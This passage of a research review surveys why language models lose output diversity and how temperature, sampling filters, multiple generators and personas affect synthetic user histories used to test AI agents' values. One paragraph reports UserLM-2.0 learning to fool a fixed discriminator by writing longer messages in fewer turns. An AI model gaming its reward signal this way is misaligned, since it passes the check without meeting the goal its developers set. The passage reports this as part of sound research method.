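In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, researchers at the University of Sheffield tracked output variety through these stages in Olmo 3, an open model family whose developers released a version after each one. They tested 13 versions, each with about seven billion weights, on 15 tasks that included summaries, stories and contested questions. For each prompt, they generated 16 answers and measured distinct phrases, embedding distance, logical contradiction between answers, and the Vendi score.

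The 12 post-trained versions belong to three lines. The Think line began with 2.3 million worked solutions from two teacher models. The Instruct line used a similar number of examples from a broader range of sources. The RL-Zero line skipped the first two stages. The table shows how much each stage changed the average embedding distance between answers, as a percentage of the base model's.

| Line | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
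|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | Skipped | Skipped | −7 | 93% |

The Think and Instruct lines went through the same three stages but lost variety at different points, which suggests that the training data matters as well as the method. Broader data seems to have delayed the loss without preventing it, since both lines ended at about the same level. However, the two lines are hard to compare because Instruct started from the Think model after supervised fine-tuning, when that model had already collapsed. Instruct's smaller loss during its own supervised fine-tuning is therefore a partial recovery. RL-Zero kept most of its variety but solved only 50% to 61% of school maths problems, while Think solved 93%.

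Think models write out their reasoning before they answer. To test whether this format narrows the answers, the researchers made the models skip the reasoning. Accuracy fell sharply on the harder tasks, but the answers became no more varied, apart from small gains on stories and on one test of instruction following. They conclude that the loss of diversity lies in the models' weights. Turning off a generator's reasoning is therefore unlikely to make its conversations much more varied.

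The loss of variety was mostly in meaning. In the Think line's stories, the score for distinct phrases rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while the embedding distance between stories fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The effective number of stories among 16 fell from 6.9 to about 2.6. Yet a model acting as judge preferred the Think model's stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time, so the model with less variety also writes better stories. On PRISM, a set of conversations that includes contested topics, the Think line lost 78% of its variety, which is a concern if the invented user is supposed to have opinions.

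Some of the lost variety consists of mistakes, which are not worth keeping. When researchers compared only correct answers, less than 10% of the loss remained on one coding task, but 83% remained on a test of following instructions. Everyday conversation has no answer key, so a researcher cannot separate lost mistakes from lost useful variety in the same way for a synthetic history.

### Favourites in the base model

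In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) argue that post-training mainly reveals preferences that the base model already has. They gave the 100 prompts from the Artificial Hivemind study to four models from the Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 families after each stage of post-training. The average similarity between a model's answers to the same prompt was already 0.71 to 0.81 after the first stage, supervised fine-tuning, and was 0.81 to 0.84 after the last. Nearly the same prompts produced the most uniform answers after the first and last stages.

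Fortier and colleagues then fine-tuned a small Llama base model themselves, using 950 general examples and 30 metaphors of the form "X is a Y". None of them were about the five topics to be tested: time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope. The model still favoured one image for four of the five topics, such as a river for time and a photograph for nostalgia, so learning the form of the answer was enough to bring out a preference.

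Next they added one metaphor for each test topic to the training data. When it used the model's most common image for the topic, that image's share of new metaphors rose from an average of 39% to 69%, and to between 48% and 92% on individual topics. When it used the sixth most common image, that image's share reached only 1% to 12%. The model did not learn implausible images based on food, such as time as a sandwich, and 48% of its metaphors for time still used a river. It did learn the sandwich when the training data contained five to seven copies of the example, though the researchers tried repetition only with time.

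They also tested three base models without any further training. After a plain opening ("Here is a metaphor about time"), the images were fairly varied and included a rubber band and a worm. When they put "Sure! Happy to help." before that opening, Llama used a river in 87% of its metaphors, while Olmo and Qwen used a thief in 85% and 76%. Sample metaphors in the prompt also affected the output. In one test, 82% of answers used a river when the samples were familiar, compared with 27% when they were less conventional.

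Fortier and colleagues conclude that convergence is latent in base models and that fine-tuning can amplify it but not easily introduce it. Their evidence covers only metaphors on five topics, and all the training experiments used one base model. They did not trace the favourite metaphors back to the pre-training text, and in a preliminary check, frequency in that text alone could not predict them.

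In both papers, much of the narrowing is present after supervised fine-tuning, before any preference training, and base models are more varied under ordinary prompts. To counter this narrowing, the Sheffield researchers recommend taking training examples from more teacher models, but Fortier and colleagues doubt that more diverse examples would directly solve the problem. However, Fortier and colleagues changed only a handful of examples in a set of about a thousand, whereas the Sheffield study compared sets of more than two million. Both could be right if pre-training largely determines which answers a model favours and post-training determines how often it gives them.

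A base model seems to keep its variety as long as the prompt doesn't resemble a chat with an assistant, but synthetic histories are transcripts of such chats. It may be better to have a base model write something else, such as the user's diary or a list of the week's errands, and then turn the result into conversations. None of these studies tested this approach.

### Why raters reward familiar text

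Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, offer an explanation for the narrowing that occurs in preference training. People tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process, so human raters may give a typical answer a higher score than an unusual one of equal quality. Zhang and colleagues call this typicality bias. In simplified notation, their model of the reward for an answer y to a given prompt is:

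reward(y) = u(y) + α log p(y) + noise

Here u(y) is the answer's real usefulness and p(y) is its probability under the base model. If α is above zero, raters favour answers that the base model already finds likely. The best possible outcome of training on such a reward is a model that gives each answer the probability q(y):

q(y) ∝ p(y)^γ × exp(u(y) / β), where γ = 1 + α / β

The number β sets how strongly training keeps the model close to the base model. Any positive α makes γ greater than 1, which increases the share of answers that were already common. Suppose a base model ends a conversation with a landlord in one of three equally good ways: the landlord gives in (60% of the time), refuses (30%) or never replies (10%). With γ = 3, these probabilities become about 88.5%, 11.1% and 0.4%. The ending with no reply almost disappears, even though no rater thought it was worse.

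Zhang and colleagues tested for the bias using 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt, where human raters had judged both answers equally correct. The raters still tended to find the more typical answer more helpful, with an estimated α of 0.57 or 0.65, depending on which base model was used to measure typicality. This supports the idea, but the raters may have been partly rewarding some other quality that typical answers also have, such as clarity.

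The theory also leaves a large part of the loss unexplained. Zhang and colleagues had a 70-billion-weight model from the Tülu 3 family continue poems, and measured diversity as 1 minus the average similarity. Diversity was 45.4% for the base model, 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8% after preference training. The larger drop came during supervised fine-tuning, when the model was copying example answers and no ratings were involved. The loss is also partly reversible without retraining, since the same model reached about 30% when the prompt asked for several answers with their probabilities.

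### Fine-tuning on human data

If post-training narrows a model, further training on human text might widen it again. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, tested this with a measure called the collision ratio. The collision probability C is 1 minus the Simpson index, or the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt match, and the ratio compares the model's with the human one:

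C = Σ pᵢ², R = C_model / C_human

An R above 1 means the model repeats itself more than people do. An R below 1 means the model has the opposite fault, over-dispersion, and its answers vary more than people's. For example, the earlier mix of session openings (70%, 20% and 10%) has a C of 0.54. If real users' shares are 40%, 30% and 30%, their C is 0.34 and R is about 1.6.

Skobelev and colleagues fine-tuned four small assistant models on answers to three large opinion surveys. Before training, three of the models had typical ratios of 1.6 to 2.9. After training on more than about 3,000 examples, all four were within 10% of the human level on every survey. Training on fewer examples could do harm, as it did with one Qwen model that started close to human diversity. Its ratio rose to 2.22 on one survey after a little training, then fell again with more data.

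On programming problems, the models erred in both directions. The two Gemma models wrote programs that were too alike, and the two Qwen models wrote programs that differed more than human ones did. Fine-tuning on human programs moved all four closer to 1. The researchers also proved why enough data should help:

|C_human − C_model| ≤ √KL(human ‖ model)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities are from the human ones. As it approaches zero, the gap in diversity must close, but a small gap doesn't imply a small divergence. For example, if 70% of a generator's openings are complaints and 70% of real users' openings are greetings, both have the same C as long as the other shares match. R would then be 1 even though the generator produces far too many complaints.

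Over-dispersion matters for a synthetic history because real people repeat themselves. A generator that gives one user the range of a whole population will make that user a cook, a pilot and a law student on successive days. The human training data, like the comparison text, should therefore suit the user the history portrays, and survey answers from thousands of people do not. The result also gives reason to be less pessimistic than Fortier and colleagues, since a few thousand human examples changed habits that one example could not.

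UserLM, introduced in *Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025), is the best-documented model fine-tuned to write user messages. It is a Llama base model trained on 343,951 real chatbot conversations to predict the user's side from a general statement of what the user wanted. Its opening messages scored 94.55% on a measure of how little their wording overlapped, compared with 94.01% for real users and 74.42% for a prompted GPT-4o. Starting from the base model worked better than starting from the assistant version, perhaps because the assistant version had more training to undo.

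UserLM sounded natural but often wandered from its task or stopped too early. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* introduces its successor, UserLM-2.0. The developers rewarded the new model for covering the task and for fooling a discriminator, a second model trained to distinguish its messages from real ones. When the discriminator was kept fixed, UserLM-2.0 learned to fool it within 75 training steps by writing longer messages in fewer turns, so the developers retrained the discriminator every 25 steps.

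UserLM-2.0 fooled at least one of three detectors in 71.8% of conversations, compared with 10.2% for GPT-5.6-Sol, the most natural of the prompted assistants. It was trained on conversations of at most five user messages, and whether it could keep one character consistent over six months is unknown.

### Sharing the writing among several models

Different models have different habits, so mixing them should increase variety. Schaffelder and Gatt (2025), in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, tested this for fine-tuning data. They fine-tuned Llama models on answers to the same questions from one model, from four models or from people. They then measured the perplexity of the text these fine-tuned models wrote. Perplexity is low when a model can easily predict a text. The original small Llama had an average perplexity of 1.26 on text from the version trained on one model's answers, 1.38 for the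 version trained on four models' answers and 2.68 for the version trained on human answers.

Schaffelder and Gatt conclude that using several sources reduces the narrowing, but the four-model version is still much closer to the one-model version than to the human one. Part of its higher perplexity may come from style, because text that imitates Qwen or Gemma is harder for Llama to predict even if it is no more varied. The four-model data preserved variety of vocabulary better than variety of meaning. Schaffelder and Gatt acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of having several sources from that of mixing styles and safety training, and they tested only single questions and answers.

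They also found that the choice of source models affected how often the 70-billion-weight Llama gave well-written harmful answers, which matters if the subject agent trains on the history. Larger source models led to fewer of these answers when one model supplied the data, at least from small to medium, but to more of them when four models did. The questions were the same each time, so the choice of generators can change an agent's refusals even if the topics of the history stay fixed.

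In *One Model Is Not a Crowd*, Tripto, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had up to 15 models write comments on each of thousands of YouTube videos and compared the results with real comments from 2018 and 2019, before chatbots were common. In some conditions, each model received an "aspect" to write about, such as a technical comparison or a joke that fans of the channel share. The real comments were the most varied on every kind of measure. One model with aspects produced about as much variety of meaning as many models with aspects, and more than many models without them. Many models without aspects came closest to people in variety of emotion and tone, but they produced those emotions and tones in less realistic proportions.

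The first few extra models helped most, and models from the same company were more alike than models from different ones. Three models from three companies may therefore be better than ten from one. The synthetic comments also lost variety faster than the real ones as the number of comments per video grew, so a mixture of models that looks varied in a sample of ten sessions may look much less varied over a history of 180.

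Unlike a comment section, which should sound like many people, a user's history should sound like one person. If three models take turns writing the same user's messages, the grammar may change from day to day. It makes more sense to use different models for different users, or to let several models propose events and have one model write all of a user's messages. The assistant's replies can still come from the subject agent, as they do in *DolphinBench*.

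### What each choice costs

*Think Less, Label Better* (2025) gives a rough idea of how much text a researcher may have to discard. In a pipeline for technical questions and answers about telecommunications, 3.4% of a base model's output was usable, compared with 76.9% of an assistant's and 33.6% when the two were used together. At those rates, 180 usable conversations would take about 5,300 attempts with the base model, 234 with the assistant and 536 with both. UserLM-2.0 produced valid conversations 46.2% of the time, judged by its developers' own, different standard. At that rate, 180 would take about 390 attempts. The base model's yield may be better for everyday chat, which doesn't require the same technical accuracy. But a filter that rejects anything odd can remove the variety that was the reason for using a base model.

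Combining the two kinds of model can improve the result. In *BARE*, a base model writes a draft and an assistant corrects it while keeping the idea. A small model scored 35.8% on a standard test after training on maths problems made this way, with GPT-4o as the corrector, compared with 22.4% when GPT-4o wrote the problems alone. For a history, the assistant would probably keep the unusual events but replace the user's clumsy wording with its own, since models that polish human text tend to make its style more uniform.

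Traceability means being able to tell later which model, version and prompt produced each passage. It is easiest with downloadable weights, which stay the same as long as the researcher keeps the file. A company can change or withdraw a commercial assistant, and then nobody can generate a matching control history from the original model.

| Generator | Quality | Control | Traceability |
|---|---|---|---|
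| Base model | Varied, with many unusable drafts | Weak, and it may copy its examples | Good if the weights are public |
| Assistant model | Fluent, but too polite and uniform | Strong | Depends on the company keeping the version available |
| Model fine-tuned on real users | Most natural messages | Moderate, since it may omit required facts | Requires a record of the training data |
| Base draft with assistant corrections | Varied events in a more uniform style | Moderate | Requires both drafts of every session |
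| Several models | Uneven between sessions | Requires a tested prompt for each model | Requires a model label on every session |

Fine-tuning a generator also reduces the data available for comparison. As with UserLM, testing the generator against the conversations it was trained on would make it look better than it is, so some users' conversations have to be kept out of training. With several models, the main risk is switching models partway through a user's history. If one model writes January to March and another writes April to June, the user's style changes in April, and any change in the agent's values at that point could come from the new style or from the events. Randomly assigning each user one model for the whole history avoids this.

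## Setting temperature and other sampling controls

After choosing a generator, a researcher can most easily change how the software draws each token from the model's probabilities. The best-known control is temperature, a number that sets how predictable the draw is. Raising it is easy, so it is a common first remedy for repetitive text. But it mostly changes the wording, while a synthetic history usually needs more variety in its events.

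### How temperature changes the odds

If the model gives token i the probability pᵢ, then at temperature T the software draws it with this probability:

pᵢ(T) = pᵢ^(1/T) ÷ Σ pⱼ^(1/T)

A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities as they are. Lower values shift probability toward the likely tokens, and higher values shift it toward the unlikely ones. The formula is undefined at 0, so by convention that setting means always taking the most likely token.

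Suppose a user's message begins "I emailed my landlord about the", and there are four candidates for the next word. The table gives their rounded probabilities and the effective number of words (the Shannon version).

| Temperature | "leak" | "boiler" | "deposit" | "parrot" | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99.4% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 1.0 |
| 1 | 90% | 6% | 3% | 1% | 1.5 |
| 1.5 | 76% | 12.5% | 8% | 4% | 2.2 |
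| 2 | 65% | 17% | 12% | 7% | 2.8 |

Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 nearly doubles the effective number but adds no new options. The same four words stay in the same order, with "leak" still the most likely. If the model is very unlikely to write about a landlord who sells the building, a higher temperature will seldom produce one.

A real model also gives a tiny probability to every other token in its vocabulary, most of which would make no sense in the sentence. Suppose 10,000 unsuitable tokens share 0.1% of the probability equally. Their combined share rises to about 15% at temperature 1.5 and about 68% at temperature 2. Real probabilities are less evenly spread, but text becomes incoherent at high temperatures mainly because each of thousands of unlikely tokens gains a little probability.

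### Top-p and min-p

Filters remove unlikely tokens before the draw. The simplest, top-k, keeps a fixed number of the most likely tokens. Top-p instead keeps tokens in order, starting with the most likely, until their probabilities add up to a set value. In an example from Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters*, three tokens have probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. With top-p at 0.5, the software keeps the first two and drops the third. It then rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1.

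In the landlord example at temperature 1, a top-p of 0.95 keeps "leak" and "boiler". A top-p of 0.9 keeps only "leak", which removes all variety at that point in the text. The main tests in the Artificial Hivemind study used a top-p of 0.9 with a temperature of 1. Jiang and colleagues call this "maximally aggressive sampling", but sampling with this top-p filter is more conservative than sampling from the model's full probabilities.

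Min-p sampling multiplies the most likely token's probability by the min-p value and drops every token whose probability is below the result. With min-p at 0.1 and "leak" at 90%, the cutoff is 9% and only "leak" remains. If the most likely token had only 20%, the cutoff would be 2% and many more tokens could remain.

Some software applies the temperature before the filter and some applies it after, and the order can determine the result. At temperature 2, the probability of "leak" falls to 65%, so a min-p of 0.1 sets the cutoff at 6.5% and even "parrot" is just above it. If the filter is applied first, it removes every word except "leak", and changing the temperature afterward has no effect.

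Min-p is useful because it still works at high temperatures. In the example with 10,000 unsuitable tokens, at temperature 2, a top-p of 0.95 would keep more than 9,000 of them, while a min-p of 0.1 would remove them all and keep the four sensible words.

### Why new words can tell the same story

Raising the temperature can vary a text's wording without changing its plot. In a generated conversation about a landlord and a repair, a higher temperature spreads the draws more evenly over "agreed", "gave in", "backed down" and "came round", but the user gets the repair in every case. Sometimes a single token does decide the plot, and temperature 2 might raise the chance of "refused" from 6% to 17%. But the model computes every later probability from the whole text, including the prompt, so a landlord who refuses in the second message may well give in by the fourth.

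Mood is even harder to change this way because it depends on so many words. A few unlikely draws can make one phrase odd while the rest of the message stays as polite as before. If the software starts each session afresh, a bad mood can't carry over from one session to the next at any temperature.

Mistakes carry forward because they stay in the text that the model continues. Suppose one token in 10,000 is an error. A history of 180 conversations with 1,000 tokens each would contain about 18 errors, or about 180 if a higher temperature made them ten times as common. Some would be harmless typos, but others would change a fact, such as the age of the user's sister. If the generator reads its earlier sessions, it may repeat the wrong age for months.

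### What the experiments found

*Is Temperature the Creativity Parameter of Large Language Models?* (Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues, 2024) reports an early test in which Llama 2-Chat 70B wrote 100 stories from the prompt "Write a story." at each of seven temperatures from almost 0 to 2. The researchers compared each story with the one the model writes when it always picks the most likely token. Unusual stories appeared sooner at higher temperatures, but the stories' distances from that reference overlapped greatly across temperatures.

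The researchers also had 36 people rate 31 of the stories on five-point scales. For each unit of temperature, ratings rose by about 0.31 points for novelty and about 0.24 for difficulty in following the story. Raising the temperature from 0 to 2 would add only about 0.6 points of novelty. The model is now old and the sample was small. The software also sampled from only the 50 most likely tokens, so the test left out the unlikely tokens that cause most of the problems at high temperatures.

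For *AI Brown and AI Koditex*, Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025) had 13 models continue 500 English and 676 Czech texts from their first 500 words, mostly at temperatures 0 and 1. They measured vocabulary with the moving-average type-token ratio, using a window of 100 words. The ratio at temperature 1 was at least as high as at temperature 0 in every case except DeepSeek's Czech texts. Several Anthropic models were close to the human level at both settings.

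That ratio does not measure repetition across texts, and part of the gain may come from the absence of loops, since at temperature 0 some models occasionally repeated a sentence or paragraph over and over, which lowers the ratio. At temperature 1, long texts tended to drift from the topic, style or even language of the opening. In Czech, the old base model davinci-002 produced something like nonsense poetry.

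Temperature can also affect text length. GPT-4's English texts had 25% fewer words in total at temperature 1 than at 0, and its Czech texts had 41% fewer, while GPT-4o's English texts had about 4% more. Comparisons of diversity across temperatures should therefore use equal amounts of text.

*Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, by the same linguists, scores texts on broad dimensions of style, such as how narrative or abstract they are. Each dimension combines many grammatical features. Temperature had no systematic effect in either language, and the two versions of a model usually grouped together. There was at least one clear exception. GPT-3.5 in completion mode, which continues a text without a chat format, matched human style very well in English at temperature 1 but came second to last at temperature 0. The comparison is mostly between average styles, so it doesn't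 show whether a higher temperature makes individual texts differ more from one another. The average does matter when a synthetic user sounds too much like an assistant, and changing the temperature is unlikely to fix that problem.

These two studies stopped at temperature 1. *Beyond Memorization* (Padmakumar, Chen and colleagues, 2025) went up to 2 with OLMo-7B, a small base model, which completed 250 very simple stories at each setting. The researchers measured originality as the share of five-word phrases absent from the training data, and GPT-4o rated quality. Each story's novelty score was the harmonic mean of the two, which is high only if both are high.

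| Temperature | Quality | Originality | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.743 | 0.298 | 0.403 |
| 0.75 | 0.786 | 0.321 | 0.437 |
| 1 | 0.766 | 0.374 | 0.477 |
| 1.5 | 0.564 | 0.478 | 0.459 |
| 2 | 0.284 | 0.549 | 0.302 |

Originality keeps rising with temperature, but quality drops sharply above 1. The best temperature differed between stories, lines of poetry and practical puzzles, so Padmakumar and colleagues recommend tuning it for each task. (They call the novelty curve U-shaped, but it is an inverted U.) The dataset's reference stories, which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote, scored 0.359 for originality and 0.876 for quality. At temperature 1, OLMo-7B's phrases were slightly more original than those in the reference stories, but its stories were of lower quality. More original phrases do not necessarily mean more original plots, and the study did not measure how similar the stories were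 to one another.

*Improving Diversity in Language Models* (Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to measuring the variety that a history needs. It separates precision, the share of a model's output that is acceptable, from recall, the share of acceptable texts that the model's output covers. Nonsense can make a collection of texts look diverse, but it doesn't increase recall.

In nearly all their tests, lowering the temperature raised precision and reduced recall, but raising it did not have the reverse effect. On story writing and difficult coding problems, recall improved little or not at all before it fell. In a toy task where a model wrote multiplication sums, recall rose at first and then dropped to zero. Their explanation is that only a few tokens are acceptable at most points in a text, and a higher temperature moves probability towards all the rest. In their estimate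 for stories, the tokens that held 90% of a strong model's probability made up at most about 4% of its vocabulary.

Their remedy is to change the loss, the quantity that training minimizes, so that the model learns to cover more of the possible texts. With one new loss, a small OLMo model's recall on stories rose from 8.9 to 12.6 while its precision stayed at about 81. A Llama model's recall rose more, from 4.4 to 26.9, but its precision fell from 83.3 to 57.1. This approach requires training a model, so people who generate text with a commercial assistant can't use it.

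These experiments can't reliably identify the best temperature, because none covers a history of many sessions and the models date from 2025 or earlier. They do consistently show that raising the temperature well above 1 damages text, and none showed that it reliably adds new content.

### The dispute over min-p

Jiang and colleagues tested whether min-p sampling would reduce the uniformity they call the Artificial Hivemind. They set min-p to 0.1, top-p to 1 (which turns that filter off) and temperature to 2. Extreme repetition (pairs of answers with similarity above 0.9) became less common, but 81% of pairs from the same model still exceeded 0.7, and 61.2% exceeded 0.8.

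The first figure is weak evidence under the stricter baseline of Schaeffer and colleagues, where 54% to 61% of pairs with different ideas also exceeded 0.7. The gap at 0.8 is more convincing.

Schaeffer and colleagues also object that min-p was never shown to increase diversity, so its failure is weak evidence against sampling methods in general. They cite an earlier reanalysis of the human ratings that min-p's developers collected. The developers' original report left out a third of the scores, and the full data showed no advantage over ordinary sampling in quality, diversity or the balance between them. The reanalysis also found no advantage in a second human study that the developers ran afterward.

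The objection is fair but incomplete, because Jiang and colleagues also doubled the temperature, which makes individual draws more random wherever the min-p filter leaves several tokens. Their result is therefore still informative about high temperature with a filter, even if min-p itself adds nothing. It doesn't cover other methods, such as changing the prompt, which raised measured diversity when Schaeffer and colleagues tried it. The earlier version of the Hivemind paper concluded that solutions were needed in training. The revised version calls sampling methods "an important part of the solution" and training another part.

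### Models that no longer accept a temperature

Many researchers can no longer adjust these settings on the model they want to use. Claude Opus 5, like Opus 4.7, returns an error if a request sets a non-default temperature, top-p or top-k, according to Anthropic's *migration guide*. In *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user posted an error message stating that the model accepts only the default temperature of 1. OpenAI's reference page, *Create chat completion*, states that support for these settings differs between models, particularly newer reasoning models.

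Some services accept a temperature setting but ignore it, without returning an error that would alert the researcher. The software developer Vincent Schmalbach reports that Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite do this, and that later Gemini models will return an error instead. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, ignores temperature for Claude 5 Sonnet, according to its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*. A researcher who tested five temperatures through such a service would get five samples from the same setting and might conclude that temperature has no effect.

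A researcher can check whether a service applies the temperature setting by sending one open-ended prompt 20 times at the lowest temperature and 20 times at the default. If the first set is as varied as the second, the service is probably ignoring the setting. This problem doesn't arise with open-weight models, because the researcher runs the sampling software and can also control the order of the filters.

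### Choosing a setting before the value test

Where temperature can be adjusted, a sweep is the best way to set it. The researcher generates perhaps 30 sessions at each of several temperatures, such as 0.7, 0.85, 1, 1.15 and 1.3, with the same prompts and filters. If the subject agent writes the assistant's replies, the temperature should vary only for the user's messages, and the replies should keep the settings the assistant has in real use.

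Each batch needs scores for diversity, coherence and factual consistency. The diversity score should include the effective number of plots as well as a measure of wording, since wording alone will almost always favour a higher temperature. Coherence can be rated by people or by a model whose ratings the researcher has checked against people's. The researcher can measure factual consistency by counting contradictions of a fixed list of facts about the user. Because errors accumulate, the two or three most promising temperatures also need testing over several weeks of linked sessions.

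Plotting diversity against each of the other two scores shows how much those scores worsen with each increase in temperature. Suppose the effective number of outcomes is 2.0 at temperature 0.7, 2.2 at 1 and 2.3 at 1.3, while contradictions per 100 sessions rise from 3 to 4 to 15. Going from 1 to 1.3 adds almost no variety and nearly quadruples the contradictions, so 1 is the sensible choice. If a real user's log has nine outcomes, the missing ones have to come from the prompts.

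The researcher should make this choice before running any value test on the subject agent. Otherwise it is tempting to keep the temperature that gives the more interesting result. Even if the researcher resists, five independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, have about a 23% chance of producing at least one. The researcher should then record the temperature, the filters and their order, and the exact model version, and reuse them for every control history.

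## Varying prompts with personas and other seeds

Raising the temperature adds few new events to a synthetic history, so most of the variety has to come from the prompts. One way to vary them is to add a different piece of text, called a seed, to each prompt. In persona seeding, a popular form of this method, each seed is a persona, a short description of a character such as "a pediatric nurse".

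### From a billion personas to one text

In *Scaling Synthetic Data Creation with 1,000,000,000 Personas*, Ge, Chan and colleagues (2024) describe PersonaHub, a collection of 1,015,863,523 personas, equal in number to about 13% of the world's population. They built it from web pages by asking a language model who would be likely to read, write, like or dislike each page. For example, a clinical guideline on injections for children produced the persona of a pediatric nurse.

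Some people leave few traces on the web, so the researchers used a second prompt to ask the model who was close to each persona. For the nurse, the model gave a colleague, a medical supplier and a child with a chronic illness. They repeated this step six times and then removed near-duplicates, including any persona whose embedding had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with another's.

To generate a text, software inserts one persona into an ordinary request. For a chatbot conversation, the request is to guess a prompt this person might send. Another version first shows the model some real messages from WildChat, each paired with a persona that a model inferred from it. According to Ge and colleagues, this produces messages closer to those of real users. A model can then write the rest of the conversation.

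Ge and colleagues checked that different personas lead to different texts by generating pairs of maths problems from pairs of personas. The more alike the personas were, the more alike the problems tended to be, but even personas with a similarity of 0.9 mostly produced problems with a similarity of only 0.6 to 0.75. The problems became more alike when the prompt required finance and probability. The researchers conclude that PersonaHub can ensure diversity "even at a billion scale". But comparing two problems at a time reveals little about how often the same problem would recur among a million, and a score of 0.6 is hard to interpret without human-written problems for comparison.

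### Do personas make text more varied?

Kambhatla and colleagues compared requests generated from personas with requests written by people. Two persona-based collections, including one from PersonaHub, were less diverse than two human ones on all five measures. Their self-repetition scores were 5.73 and 6.96, against 2.95 and 4.10 for the human ones. The researchers don't report matching the collections for length, which affects most of these measures, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The result is still relevant to synthetic histories, because the user's side of a history consists largely of such requests.

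Their creative-writing experiment, described earlier for its length limits, also tested personas. Models answered with no persona, a detailed one from PersonaHub, or a short one made from the detailed one's opening words. A detailed persona might be a PR manager who knows about press releases for influencers, and the short version would be "a PR manager". In this table, lower scores mean more diversity.

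| Condition | DeepSeek-V3, grammar | DeepSeek-V3, self-repetition | Llama-3.3-70B, grammar | Llama-3.3-70B, self-repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No persona | 5.50 | 0.86 | 5.73 | 1.89 |
| Short persona | 5.01 | 0.54 | 5.41 | 2.39 |
| Detailed persona | 4.90 | 0.59 | 5.38 | 2.50 |
| Length limit only | 4.95 | 0.11 | 5.16 | 0.52 |
| Length limit and detailed persona | 4.71 | 0.09 | 5.04 | 0.68 |
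| Human answers | 4.91 | 0.55 | 4.91 | 0.55 |

The grammar score is the part-of-speech compression ratio. For DeepSeek-V3, a detailed persona brought it down to the human level, but a short persona or a length limit without a persona did nearly as well. For Llama, personas made the grammar more varied but increased self-repetition. Combining a persona with a length limit gave the best grammar scores for both models, so personas do have some effect. But personas also made the lengths of DeepSeek's answers more uniform, which is a drawback if real users' messages range from two words to two paragraphs.

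Personas did better in an older experiment by Chen and colleagues, who devised the diversity score based on grouping ten texts at a time. In 2024 they had GPT-4o write educational text for pretraining small models, using 620,000 topics from Wikipedia as seeds. They then added a style to each prompt, such as an academic textbook or a blog post, and finally a persona. Styles and personas raised their diversity score, and the models trained on text with both did best on common benchmarks. Simpler diversity measures, such as the compression ratio, ranked the same datasets inconsistently.

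The two studies used personas differently, so they don't contradict each other. In Chen and colleagues' prompts, the persona was the intended reader, and GPT-4o picked one that suited the topic from a few random options. A text about magnets needs different content for a child than for an engineer. Kambhatla and colleagues kept the tasks fixed and had the model write in the persona's voice, which is closer to what a synthetic history requires.

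Two studies of hostile online comments also found benefits from personas. In *Beyond Static Benchmarks* (2026), personas increased the variety of wording and categories overall, although part of GPT-4o's gain came from fewer refusals. *PersonaHate* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.61 between the distance between two personas and the distance between their outputs. These gains may not carry over to everyday chat, because a speaker's identity probably matters more in an insult than in a request for a recipe.

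The choice of personas also matters. In *Breaking Homogeneity*, Moon, Cho and colleagues (2026) searched for sets of personas that differ widely from one another. One of their methods selects personas from a fixed pool to make the two most similar ones as different as possible. Another has a model rewrite personas over many rounds and keeps those least similar to the others. In a test of finding unusual uses for everyday objects, the rewritten personas raised diversity by 78.8% over a prompt without a persona, and 98.5% of the answers were still valid. On prompts from the Artificial Hivemind study, answers were nearly twice as far apart with the rewritten personas as with random ones.

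However, the rewritten personas are unusual by design. A random set of personas included a close match for 58.9% of the candidates, while the rewritten set included one for only 0.2%. Unusual personas may be useful for brainstorming, but they are unsuitable for a study of ordinary users.

### Why voice, mood and plot often stay the same

A PersonaHub persona is usually one or two sentences about someone's work and interests, because a model inferred it from a text that person might read. It rarely mentions how the person types, what annoys them or what happened to them last week. When the prompt doesn't specify these details, the generator uses its defaults.

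The examples that Ge and colleagues print show this. An article generated with a persona interested in Australian plants has a title that begins "Unlocking the Secrets of", and the title of one generated with a persona interested in old buildings begins "Unveiling the Secrets of". In both articles, the narrator states a profession, promises to share knowledge and experience, and then gives a numbered list. In the maths problems, a chemist and a linguist are both called Dr. Smith.

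Kambhatla and colleagues' samples show the same pattern. DeepSeek-V3 recommended Napa Valley and Muir Woods for day trips from San Francisco whether it was given no persona, that of a PR manager, or that of a PR manager for influencers. The last answer added that the places would suit travel videos. Across all prompts, the average similarity between DeepSeek's answers with detailed and short personas was 0.79. Similarity tended to be higher for longer prompts (correlation 0.36), which the researchers take as a sign that detailed instructions override the persona. If they are right, personas may have little effect in synthetic histories, where prompts often specify the date, earlier events and the facts to convey.

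When a persona does change the voice, it may produce a stock character. Llama, playing "a savvy talent agent", began its advice on staying calm with "Breathe, darling." One such agent is believable, but fifty of them in a study would vary very little. Kambhatla and colleagues cite several studies of stereotyping and caricature in persona prompting. In one, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson warn that models replacing human participants can misportray and "flatten" identity groups. The lack of variety among Dong and Yakura's simulated writers is consistent with this warning.

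There is little evidence that longer personas make generated text more diverse. *DeepPersona* generates personas with hundreds of attributes each, using categories found in real conversations with ChatGPT. These personas cover 32% more attributes than earlier ones, but that figure doesn't measure the diversity of text generated from them. Kambhatla and colleagues found that extra detail in a persona hardly changed the diversity of the text.

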